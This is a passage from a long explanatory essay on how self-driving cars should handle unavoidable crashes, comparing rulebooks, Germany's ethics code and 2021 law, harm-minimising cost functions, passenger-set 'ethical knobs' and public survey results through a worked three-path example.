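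In a rulebook, a rule is a formula that gives every possible outcome, including the movements of everyone on the scene, a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. A crude rule would score 0 for a car that stays below the limit and 1 for any car that exceeds it, so if a car had to speed for a moment, slowing down again would not lower its score. A better rule counts the time spent above the limit, or multiplies that time by the excess speed. For crashes with people, the three-laws approach is based only on whether a collision happens. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies instead, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

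The rulebook itself is a set of rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. The ranking of rules produces a ranking of outcomes as follows:

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

If the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares two outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, just as alphabetical order compares words letter by letter.

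Censi and colleagues illustrate the method with four ways of dealing with an obstacle:

| Path | Obstacle blocks the way | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: take a longer path across the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

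The rule against being blocked is at the top and path length is at the bottom. Path a is therefore the worst, and c beats d because it is shorter. But if the rulebook does not rank lane keeping against clearance, it leaves b and c unranked. Path b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane keeping, and the two tie on the only higher rule. A designer who ranks clearance above lane keeping gets c, while the opposite ranking gives b. Censi and colleagues saw the chosen path change in the same way when they ran the two rulebooks on their planner for a Renault Zoe. They regard the unranked version as useful too, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers.

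Rules about blame raise harder moral questions. In another experiment, the planner received a false report that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and were moving slowly towards the car. One was in the car's own lane, driving against the traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 9.5² / (2 × 3.5) = 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so it would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others had caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle.

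Under the second rulebook, the car therefore crashes harder to avoid being at fault. This is defensible if the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and has a right not to be hit. But a strict ranking of rules ignores how much worse one outcome is than another. Unless a separate rule about injuries ranks above the rule about fault, the car would have to choose a fatal crash caused by somebody else over a scratched bumper that it caused itself.

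Strict priority also works poorly for continuous quantities such as risk. Two paths almost never carry exactly the same risk, so if the top rule compares exact risks, the lower rules will almost never matter. A threshold solves this problem. In the Renault experiment, for example, the clearance rule gives a score of zero to every path that leaves enough room, and lower rules then choose among those paths. Designers can also combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings back the trade-offs the ranking was meant to avoid, but only within that rank.

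Censi and colleagues wrote that their production software had about 15 rules. They estimated that fully covering the rules of the road in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, down to rules such as not scaring farm animals. They show mathematically that a designer can add a rule at the bottom, rank two unranked rules or merge rules of equal rank without reversing any existing preference between outcomes. Inserting a rule higher up could reverse one. They put human safety at the top but consider the order of the other groups open to debate. They want public discussion and regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability.

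### The duty of care and the rarity of dilemmas

Some engineers and lawyers think that existing law already provides most of these priorities. Under the duty of care, road users must take reasonable care to avoid harming each other. On this view, a driverless car should obey traffic law, keep a safe distance and slow down when visibility is poor. If somebody then steps in front of it, it should brake but not swerve into anyone else. Designers do not have to decide whose life matters more, they argue, because the law already specifies the care owed to each person.

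The best-known industry version of this view is responsibility-sensitive safety, a 2017 model from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driving technology. It translates the duty of care into safe distances and required responses, so that a car that follows them should never cause a crash. Censi and colleagues say that their rulebook for at-fault collisions fully captures the idea. Britain adopted a similar standard in its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

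A second argument, often made alongside the first, is that dilemmas are so rare, and their outcomes so uncertain, that engineers should spend their time preventing crashes. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), an article on the limits of law for self-driving cars, lists this among the main criticisms of the trolley problem.

Goodall answered both arguments in 2014. Even perfect driverless cars would encounter animals, pedestrians and cyclists, which were involved in 256,000, 73,000 and 51,000 American crashes respectively in 2000. Few of those crashes were dilemmas, so the figures show only that crashes will continue. His stronger point is that a car on a public road can reduce, but not eliminate, its chance of entering what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, where every possible movement ends in a crash. To eliminate that chance, the car would have to react to every driver who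 approaches a queue at speed, including those who move into a turning lane at the last moment, because their approach looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision.

Goodall also argues that a car can behave unethically even when its owner is not liable, and that it should protect people who are at fault too. The law is also often too vague for a computer to follow. In an example he takes from the philosopher Patrick Lin, a fallen branch blocks the lane and the opposite lane is empty. A sensible driver would cross the double yellow line, but a car that follows the law literally would wait until somebody removed the branch. Legislators could add an exception, but they would then have to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can never identify objects with certainty.

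The size of a fleet further weakens the argument from rarity. The Bavarian institute bidt, which studies digital change, notes that cars with similar programming all repeat the same decision, so an event that one driver will never face in a lifetime may happen regularly across a fleet.

Dilemmas are rare, so designers have good reason to spend more effort on brakes and sensors. They still need to choose a rule for dilemmas, because the car's planning software will select some path when one occurs. If nobody has thought about the case, the choice will depend on weights that engineers set for ordinary driving. Censi and colleagues, who worked in the industry, describe trolley problems as "something to solve in a split second".

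In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group that advised the European Commission (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) treats dilemmas as a limit case of ordinary risk management, partly because the line between the two may be hard to draw. The group does not specify an outcome for each dilemma. A car's behaviour is acceptable by default if the car followed the group's ethical and legal principles throughout the lead-up to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. In the shared example, an investigator would therefore want to know whether the car slowed down as it approached the crossing, which may matter more than its final choice of path.

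### The German code and the law that followed

Germany produced the most detailed official rules on dilemmas. In 2016 the transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the national automobile club and consumer federation. The commission (2017) published 20 rules in June 2017. Luetge (2017), a member, notes in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* that few if any countries had drawn up a broad ethics code of this kind before regulating. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

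Rule 5 puts prevention first, through defensive driving, better brakes and, where necessary, limits on where the cars may operate. When a hazard is unavoidable, Rule 7 gives human life top priority and requires a car to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The Commission knew that the rule could give bad results, because damage to property might cause an oil spill from a tanker or a power cut across a city. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would give good results in most cases.

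Rule 9 deals with choices between people. It has four parts:

- Cars may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

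The Commission reconciles its ban on offsetting victims with its permission to reduce their number by considering what the programmer knows. It cites a 2006 aviation security case in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected the sacrifice of innocent people to save others. A commission member told Just Auto that the authorities can identify the people on a hijacked plane, whereas a programmer writes a general rule without knowing who its victims will be. If the rule lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in the interest of each road user beforehand, including those it later kills. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance although it harms a few people whom nobody can name.

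The argument is sound but incomplete, because a rule that counts victims may not lower everyone's risk equally. If pedestrians often cross in groups and cyclists mostly ride alone, a fleet that minimises the number of victims will tend to steer towards cyclists. Cyclists could then fairly object that the rule was never in their interest. The Commission thought it reasonable to choose the action that would kill the fewest people when several lives are already in immediate danger, but its members could not fully agree and called for further study.

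The Commission also doubted whether programmers should settle such cases. In its example, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. A human driver can decide whether to accept death, but a programmer who decides in advance takes that choice away, even if the decision is right. Rule 8 therefore holds that nobody can standardise genuine dilemmas or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. The worry about autonomy is serious, but a driverless car must still do something in these cases, and the rule does not specify what.

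Parliament turned part of the code into law in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the Road Traffic Act now requires a car's accident avoidance system to avoid and reduce damage and to give human life the highest priority. If harm to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people differently by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The provision does not ban offsetting victims, set a rule about numbers or protect uninvolved people. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore writes of the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Since the number of people on a path is not a personal characteristic, a car could comply whether or not it counts victims.

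The law is more precise about ordinary driving. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a government bill, treats the blocked lane differently from Gerdes and Thornton. If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe state and propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. Lane keeping is thus a constraint that only a person can relax. The bill also requires the car to refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, so protecting humans comes before obeying them, as in Asimov's laws.

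### Other official codes

Bonnefon and colleagues are more willing to let a car break a traffic rule. They see traffic rules as a means to safety, so policymakers could change a rule, hand the decision to a human, or let the car break the rule if it can explain why afterwards. A car might, for example, mount the kerb to let an ambulance through. But they don't accept comfort or efficiency as reasons to break a rule. By their standard, a car could not cross a line merely to save its passenger time, even if a planner of the kind that Gerdes and Thornton describe would choose that manoeuvre.

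The European experts also want cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer a larger share of deaths than their share of time on the road, policymakers may require manufacturers to reduce the difference, for instance by programming cars to give cyclists more room, but the total harm to other groups must not rise. The experts expect acceptable behaviour in dilemmas to result from continuously managing risk in this way, so they offer no list of whom to spare. A later planning algorithm was an attempt to put these recommendations into code.

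More recent official texts have concentrated on procedure. Germany's implementing ordinance, which Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended in May 2026, requires manufacturers to submit a catalogue of test scenarios and to show that their cars can cope with environmental conditions that tests cannot reproduce. The federal motor transport authority then checks the cars against technical requirements. *According to Whose Morals?* says that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight but prescribes no substantive moral rules. The article argues that developers therefore need publicly agreed principles, since a hidden ranking of lives in software would lack legitimacy even if the ranking were good.

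### How the codes compare with public preferences

The codes and the public agree most clearly on animals. Rule 7 requires a car to sacrifice an animal to prevent an injury to a person, and the preference for humans over pets was among the strongest in the Moral Machine. The Commission adds that when no person is in danger, a car should protect highly developed animals ahead of ordinary property, a choice the website did not test.

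Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save more lives, but the codes take no clear view on numbers. The German Commission permits general programming to save more lives but forbids offsetting one victim against another. Part of this gap comes from the website's dilemmas, which involved certain victims and so were close to the case the Commission forbids. They did not test whether people would accept a general policy that lowered everybody's risk in advance, which the Commission considers defensible.

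The sharpest conflict is over age. Visitors strongly favoured the young, but the German code and the statute both forbid any such preference. The conflict shrinks, but does not disappear, when a survey offers equal treatment as an option. For gender and fitness, most people then choose equal treatment, which is consistent with the code.

Bonnefon and colleagues also suggest a way to protect children without ranking lives. Because young children move unpredictably, a car may slow down and leave more space near them, just as it may for wheelchair users or people in a large group. This reduces the danger to children before an emergency arises. It would probably satisfy many people who want cars to protect children, but not those who want a car to hit an elderly person instead of a child when it can't avoid hitting one of them.

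The codes are less clear about people who break traffic rules. The public moderately favours pedestrians who cross legally. Rule 9 doesn't mention guilt or innocence, but its protection of uninvolved people may also favour those pedestrians, depending on what "uninvolved" means.

### Who is uninvolved in the shared example

A designer could turn the last part of rule 9 into a short rulebook for the shared example. The top rule scores each path by the risk it creates for uninvolved people. If the cyclist is the only uninvolved person, paths A and C score 0 and path B scores 0.45, so the car rejects B. The next rule gives a path 1 if it leaves the lane and 0 if it doesn't. Path A scores 0 and C scores 1, so the car takes A and brakes in its lane, with a 30% chance of death for each of the two pedestrians.

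The lane-keeping rule affects the car's choice more than the rule protecting the cyclist. Only path A stays in lane, so the car would choose it even if the two rules swapped places or the first one were removed. If the second rule protected pedestrians instead, the car would take path C. A normally minor traffic rule therefore determines whether two pedestrians or one passenger bears the main danger.

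It is hard to see why lane keeping should have such high priority. In a simpler example from Censi and colleagues, a car crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle, because avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane. In that example, however, nobody is in the other lane. Path A is justified by the idea that a car may not leave its lane if doing so shifts harm to someone else. That is a strong reason not to steer at the cyclist, but a weaker reason to avoid the barrier, since the person harmed on path C is the car's own passenger.

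Rule 9 does not define the people who are "not involved", and each plausible definition has different consequences. A threshold is also necessary, because even braking carries a 1% risk for the passenger. The table assumes that the rule removes any path that gives an uninvolved person a chance of death of 10% or more, and that lane keeping then decides among the remaining paths:

| Who counts as uninvolved | People in the example | Paths removed | Final choice |
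|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in danger only if the car turns towards them | Cyclist | B | A |
| Anyone who did not cause the emergency | Cyclist and passenger | B and C | A |
| Anyone outside the car | Cyclist and pedestrians | A and B | C |
| Anyone not taking part in traffic | Nobody | None | A |

The last definition has some support in German law. The 2021 bill lists the people whom a supervisor's manoeuvre must not endanger, and it distinguishes those "taking part in traffic" from "uninvolved" people. By that usage, a cyclist on the road and pedestrians on a crossing are taking part in traffic, and only someone like a diner at a pavement café is uninvolved. Rule 9 would then give the cyclist no protection.

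Counting everyone outside the car as uninvolved fits the wording of rule 9 better in one respect, because the car creates most of the danger and its passenger benefits from the trip. But this reading leads to path C, and the Commission also denied that a vehicle's user has a duty to die for others. It wrote that self-protection does not automatically rank below the protection of innocent people. It also repeated that those involved in the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not. If both principles were absolute, they would forbid all three paths, leaving the designer no better off than with Asimov's First Law.

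A definition based on fault avoids this deadlock but treats the pedestrians harshly. Because they crossed against the signal, they would lose the protection that the cyclist and the passenger keep. The children playing on the Commission's hillside road would lose it too, because they also helped to cause the emergency. A designer who wanted to protect them would need an exception for children, but the code forbids distinctions by age.

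## Minimising total harm, and who sets the weights

A planner that minimises total harm does not need to know who is uninvolved. It treats a death as equally bad whoever dies, and adds up everyone's risk on each path:

total harm of a path = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of harm to person i on that path, sᵢ is the severity of that harm, and Σ means the sum over everyone the path could affect. The car takes the path with the smallest total. This is the utilitarian cost function. In the shared example death is the only harm, so every severity is 1 and the totals are expected deaths:

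| Path | Two pedestrians | Passenger | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.61 |
| B: swerve towards the cyclist | 0 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| C: swerve into a barrier | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |

Path B has the smallest total, so the car swerves towards the cyclist.

Goodall names ease of computation as the main advantage of this approach. Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that utilitarianism gives no clear answer when a car must kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. This is a problem for a planner that only counts people, but one that adds up probabilities will rarely face an exact tie. Paths B and C, for example, each place most of the risk on one person, but their totals still differ.

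A stronger argument for minimising the sum is based on what people would choose if they did not know which person in the crash they would be. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe a car that can go straight, with a 0.9 chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 0.6 chance of killing each of three passers-by. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.8. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would prefer the car to go straight, because their risk would be 0.9 / 4 = 0.225, compared with 1.8 / 4 = 0.45 if it swerved. In the shared example, the same reasoning gives a risk of about 15% on path A, 12% on path B and 12.5% on path C. Like the German Commission's case for rules made in advance, the argument is weaker for people who already know how they will usually be travelling, such as daily cyclists.

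### Where the numbers come from

The probability of harm depends on the chance of a collision and on how the collision would affect each person. Geisslinger's planner estimates that effect from the closing speed, the masses and the area of impact, which depends on the angle. The type of road user therefore matters a great deal. In a collision with a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s, a 75 kg pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s, while a 15-tonne truck's changes by only 0.9 m/s.

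A cruder method scores each type of crash from accident statistics. Millan Blanquel's doctoral thesis, *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (2021), used American records of fatal crashes. Hitting a pedestrian scores 0.17, a tree 0.071 and a parked vehicle 0.012. A type of crash scores higher if it has caused more deaths, so a common type may outscore a rarer one that is deadlier each time it happens. A head-on crash scores only 0.010 in the thesis's table, less than hitting a parked vehicle, but 0.072 in the simulation logs. The scores ignore speed, and Millan Blanquel acknowledges that the system treats every collision with a pedestrian as fatal.

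Comparing injuries short of death requires a common scale. Contissa and colleagues suggest, for illustration, 0.6 for losing the use of both legs and 0.3 for losing the use of one. If going straight would certainly paralyse both legs of one pedestrian, and swerving would certainly paralyse one leg of each of three passers-by, the totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so the car goes straight. If the loss of both legs were instead set at 1.0, the car would swerve. Crash tests cannot determine which scale is right.

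Small errors can change who is hit. In the shared example, the totals for B and C differ by only 0.03. The car would choose the barrier if it estimated the cyclist's risk at above 0.48 instead of 0.45, or the passenger's risk at the barrier at below 0.37 instead of 0.40. It would brake in lane if it estimated each pedestrian's risk on path A at below 0.23, or if its cameras missed one of the two pedestrians, which would lower A's total to 0.31.

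A utilitarian can answer that choosing wrongly between nearly equal paths does little harm. If the car wrongly takes C instead of B, expected deaths rise by 0.03. But overlooking a pedestrian raises them by 0.14, and even the smaller mistake moves most of the danger from one person to another. An investigator would have to explain to a family that a 7% error in an estimate determined who faced most of the danger.

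The total also depends on whose injuries the software counts. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* describes a hypothetical case in which a driverless car has stopped at an intersection to let children cross, and a pickup truck is bearing down on it from behind. If the car counts only injuries from its own collisions, driving out of the way adds nothing to the total, even though it may leave the children in the truck's path.

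### Harm to bystanders and to people in helmets

The cyclist in the shared example can object that they were in no danger until the car turned to save other people. Goodall calls this the main obstacle to utilitarianism, which does not recognise the rights of individuals. A rule that adds up harm does not distinguish between leaving someone in danger and putting someone in danger.

Legal writers disagree about whether that difference survives when a programmer makes the choice in advance. Under the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse harm done to prevent other harm, Millan Blanquel and colleagues think it may be acceptable to target someone who was going to be hurt anyway, but not to swerve into an unsuspecting passer-by. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would excuse a programmer for choosing the larger number of deaths. A human driver who stays on course and hits several pedestrians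 can plead that swerving would have meant actively killing someone else, but a programmer has deliberately chosen both when the car swerves and when it goes straight.

They are right that a programmer cannot describe going straight as mere inaction. But that does not answer the cyclist, who objects to the car's turn, not to the programmer's state of mind. A designer can meet the objection by adding a constraint that protects uninvolved people. If the constraint rules out path B, the smallest remaining total is 0.50 and the car hits the barrier. This adds three deaths in every hundred such crashes, which seems a modest increase, although it falls on the passengers.

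Another objection concerns people who protect themselves. Goodall's car, which steers at the motorcyclist with a helmet, shows the problem most clearly with numbers. Suppose that a crash would kill the rider with a helmet 25% of the time and the rider without one 40% of the time:

| How the car chooses | Risk to the rider with a helmet | Risk to the rider without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total harm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
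| Coin toss | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.325 |

Compared with a coin toss, minimising harm reduces expected deaths by 0.075, but it doubles the risk to the careful rider and removes all risk from the careless one. Goodall adds that a car following this rule, if it had to hit one of two vehicles, would hit the one with the higher safety rating, which most people would consider unfair.

One reply is that a good utilitarian would consider more than the single crash. If riders gave up their helmets to avoid becoming targets, more of them would die in ordinary accidents, so a rule that took this into account would ignore helmets. The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on riders doing this, and few would, because dilemmas are rare and a helmet helps in every other crash. Targeting riders because they wear helmets is unfair even if nobody changes their behaviour.

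A designer could instead leave helmets and safety ratings out of the severity estimates, as Geisslinger and colleagues did with age. Both riders would then have the same estimated harm, and the car would need a tie-breaker. Ignoring this information means saving fewer lives, so a designer who accepts that no longer believes that only total harm matters.

### What people want from their own car

Even people who approve of minimising harm may not want to ride in a car that does it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. The three researchers later belonged to the Moral Machine team. They recruited 1,928 Americans in total through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each of them 25 cents. The main results were these:

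| Survey | Participants | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car sacrifice its one passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 76% thought this more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each kind of car, if you would be riding in it with someone else, such as a family member? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
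| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among several programs? | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require such sacrifices? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every version |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government required it to minimise deaths? | Median likelihood of 21 with the requirement, 59 without |

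In the fourth survey, a program that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten people scored well on all three questions, including the one about the participant's own car. The score for buying fell when the person who died was the passenger, so participants did not simply dislike sacrifice. They rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car, but the average stayed above the midpoint of the scale, so they did not abandon their moral view to suit themselves.

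Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any. Rahwan told MIT News that the result would be a "tragedy" if everyone chose a self-protective car. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that buyers' self-interest also gives manufacturers a reason to program their cars selfishly. A law could stop this, but the sixth survey suggests it would deter buyers. If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, the deaths caused by slower adoption could outnumber the lives saved by the law.

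An outside commentator interviewed by Science News was less worried, arguing that accidents would decline even if every driverless car protected its passengers, because such cars don't speed, drive drunk or text. That is a good argument against waiting for a perfect rule, but it does not show that a selfish rule is as good as an impartial one, since cars following either rule would have these safety advantages.

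The surveys did not use a representative sample, and every scenario made death certain. Most participants had presumably never ridden in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such early opinions might not last. Willingness to buy may also be the wrong test for a taxi service such as Waymo's, whose passengers do not own the car, though they could still refuse to ride in it.

The conflict may be milder when the choice is about risk instead of certain death, because accepting a slightly higher risk in ordinary traffic is much easier than agreeing to die. In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and co-authors showed people interactive pictures of traffic and asked how a driverless car should move. Participants were willing to take on some risk for the benefit of other road users.

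GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, did not show the same conflict. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave it the questions from the first and third surveys, in 200 separate sessions per survey. When told to imagine a family member in the car, it rated its willingness to buy a harm-minimising car at 66 out of 100 and a protective one at 14. The human averages were about 27 and 46. A manufacturer that surveyed such a model instead of customers would have missed the conflict.

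### Letting the passenger choose

Contissa and colleagues would let passengers settle the conflict themselves with an "ethical knob". It has three basic settings: altruistic mode, in which the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people; egoistic mode, in which it always protects its passengers; and impartial mode, in which it minimises deaths. A passenger could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is on board. If only people outside the car are in danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

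Three positions are too few for a planner that works with probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger's life has a weight k between 0 and 1, and the life of anyone else has a weight of 1 − k. Applied to a whole crash, this gives:

cost = k × passenger's risk + (1 − k) × total risk to the others

At k = 0.6, the passenger's life counts one and a half times as much as another person's. If swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 0.9 chance of killing someone outside, the weighted harm is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the risk to the person outside were 0.7, the weighted harm of going straight would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

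The shared example gives a different path at each of the three main positions:

| Knob | Path A | Path B | Path C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, altruistic | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 | C: barrier |
| k = 0.5, impartial | 0.305 | 0.235 | 0.25 | B: cyclist |
| k = 1, egoistic | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | A: brake in lane |

The car switches from C to B at about k = 0.48 and from B to A at about k = 0.94. The impartial setting is very close to the first boundary, so if a passenger turned the knob down slightly, to 0.47, the car would hit the barrier instead of the cyclist. The car takes path A only when the passenger's life counts more than 15 times as much as anyone else's. At that setting, it adds 0.15 expected deaths among people outside the car to spare its passenger a risk of 0.01. It also does exactly what a cautious, law-abiding car would do, so a witness could not tell from the braking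 that the setting was selfish.

Extreme settings produce results that few people would defend. Contissa and colleagues consider a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's. Going straight will certainly kill a pedestrian, while swerving has a 2% chance of killing the passenger. The weighted harm is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for going straight and 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 for swerving, so the car goes straight and kills the pedestrian. Contissa and colleagues want legislators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be, and would hold the manufacturer liable as well as the passenger if the knob allowed an illegal choice. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings.

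The legal case for the knob rests on who is in danger. A driver who kills to save their own life can often plead necessity, but a programmer, who faces no danger, may not be able to. With a knob, the choice belongs to the passenger, who might escape criminal punishment while still owing compensation. The argument is ingenious but doubtful, because the defence normally requires a present danger and the passenger sets the knob before the trip, when there is none.

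The knob does not remove the social dilemma either. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović expects most people to choose selfish settings and cites a poll in which 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. The knob makes driverless cars easier to sell by giving buyers the protection they want, but it puts people who have no say in the setting at greater risk.

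### Choosing a moral theory from a menu

Millan Blanquel and colleagues, at the University of Sheffield, offer the passenger moral theories in place of a number. The passenger picks one of six on the car's screen, and the car uses it only when it cannot avoid a collision. Each theory puts the same eight concerns in a different order. The lowest priorities are always animals and then objects, while the top of the list varies:

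| Setting | Highest priority | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Harm as few people as possible | Do the least damage to people |
| Distributive justice | Do the least damage to people | Harm as few people as possible |
| Deontological | Protect people outside the car, and equally any children or incapacitated people inside | Harm as few people as possible |
| Kantian | Protect people outside the car | Harm as few people as possible |
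| Altruist | Protect people outside the car | Protect the passengers |
| Ethical egoist | Protect the passengers | Protect people outside the car |

The law limits every setting. It bars the car from sacrificing two or more lives to save one, so the egoist setting is unavailable when the people outside outnumber the passengers. This rules it out in the shared example, which has one passenger and three people outside. The altruist setting would choose path C, where the people outside face the least risk.

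Millan Blanquel later reduced the six theories to five by dropping the separate deontological setting, and tested them in four simulated emergencies. In two of the emergencies, all five cars made the same manoeuvre. In the other two, the utilitarian and egoist cars kept going and hit a pedestrian, while the other three steered into another vehicle. The utilitarian car therefore behaved like the egoist car in all four emergencies.

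The reason is how the program defines harm. In one emergency, a car with two passengers could either hit a pedestrian or turn into a parked vehicle. The utilitarian program compared two people with one, gave priority to the passengers and hit the pedestrian. The thesis gives a parked vehicle a severity score of 0.012 and a pedestrian 0.17. Even counting the parked vehicle once for each passenger gives 0.024, so a car that minimised total risk would have turned. Passengers learn little from a setting's label unless they also know what the software counts.

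### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reject personal settings and defend a mandatory one. Bracanović sets out their argument, which treats the choice of setting as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone does worse if all are. The following invented figures show how this could work. They give one person's yearly risk of death, per million, from their own car's choices plus the choices of other people's cars:

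| This person's car | Other cars protect their passengers | Other cars minimise harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protects its passenger | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Minimises harm | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 2 = 5 |

Whatever others do, this person's risk is 2 in a million lower in a protective car. But if everyone chooses a protective car, each person's risk is 7 in a million, whereas it would be 5 if every car minimised total harm. People who are willing to make sacrifices will eventually notice that others are taking advantage of them and change their setting. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one standard on manufacturers: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

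The argument is attractive because it relies on self-interest, without requiring altruism. But it assumes that people are exposed to other cars to a similar degree. For someone who meets other cars a quarter as often, the risk would be 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 in the selfish world and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 in the regulated one. The rule would increase that person's risk, so they could not accept it on grounds of self-interest alone.

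Bracanović objects to both personal and mandatory settings. Selfish settings use other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. A mandatory setting does the same on behalf of the state, and takes a life-or-death decision away from the people it affects. He argues that a democratic vote would not fix this, because a majority can be wrong. His utilitarian objection draws on the survival lottery, a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. The scheme saves lives, but everyone would live in fear of being picked. Bracanović thinks that cars programmed to sacrifice people could spread similar anxiety.

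The comparison is stronger for path B, where the car picks out someone who was safe, than for path C, where the passenger is riding in the car that creates the danger. A mandatory setting would also lower most people's overall risk on the road, so much of the fear would be misplaced. But people's low willingness to buy regulated cars suggests that they would still feel it.

Bracanović proposes a car with no programmed rules for choosing one life over another. If such a car simply brakes in its lane, it takes path A, which has the most expected deaths of the three paths. This may be defensible as a refusal to choose victims, but a regulator who adopts it has also chosen a mandatory setting.

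### How the rule compares with public preferences

Minimising harm agrees with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, sparing more lives. The rule and the preference lead to the same choice when every outcome is certain and death is the only harm.

Harm minimisation matches survey responses less well on how large the gain must be to justify sacrificing the passenger. If deaths are certain, a harm-minimising car sacrifices its passenger as soon as it can save two other people. In the second survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, approval rose gradually with the number of pedestrians, and the preference for sacrifice was strong once it could save five or more. Many people seem to want a clear gain before a car kills its own passenger, while the cost function favours sacrifice for any gain, even 0.03 of a death.

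Public preferences give little support for choosing path B over path C. Each path puts most of the danger on one person, so the preference for sparing more lives does not help choose between them. The Moral Machine's weak preference for pedestrians over passengers would favour swerving into the barrier, if the cyclist counts as a pedestrian. The 23% approval for sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian would favour swerving towards the cyclist instead, but in that survey the car could protect its passenger by staying on course. In the shared example the car has to swerve either way, and neither study asked people about that.

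## Sharing risk fairly among road users

A rule that only adds up harm does not account for who bears it. In the shared example, it puts almost all of the danger on the cyclist because this results in 0.03 fewer expected deaths than hitting the barrier. Other designs also factor in each person's risk, and may allow a higher total risk to keep one person's share down.

### Protecting the person in most danger

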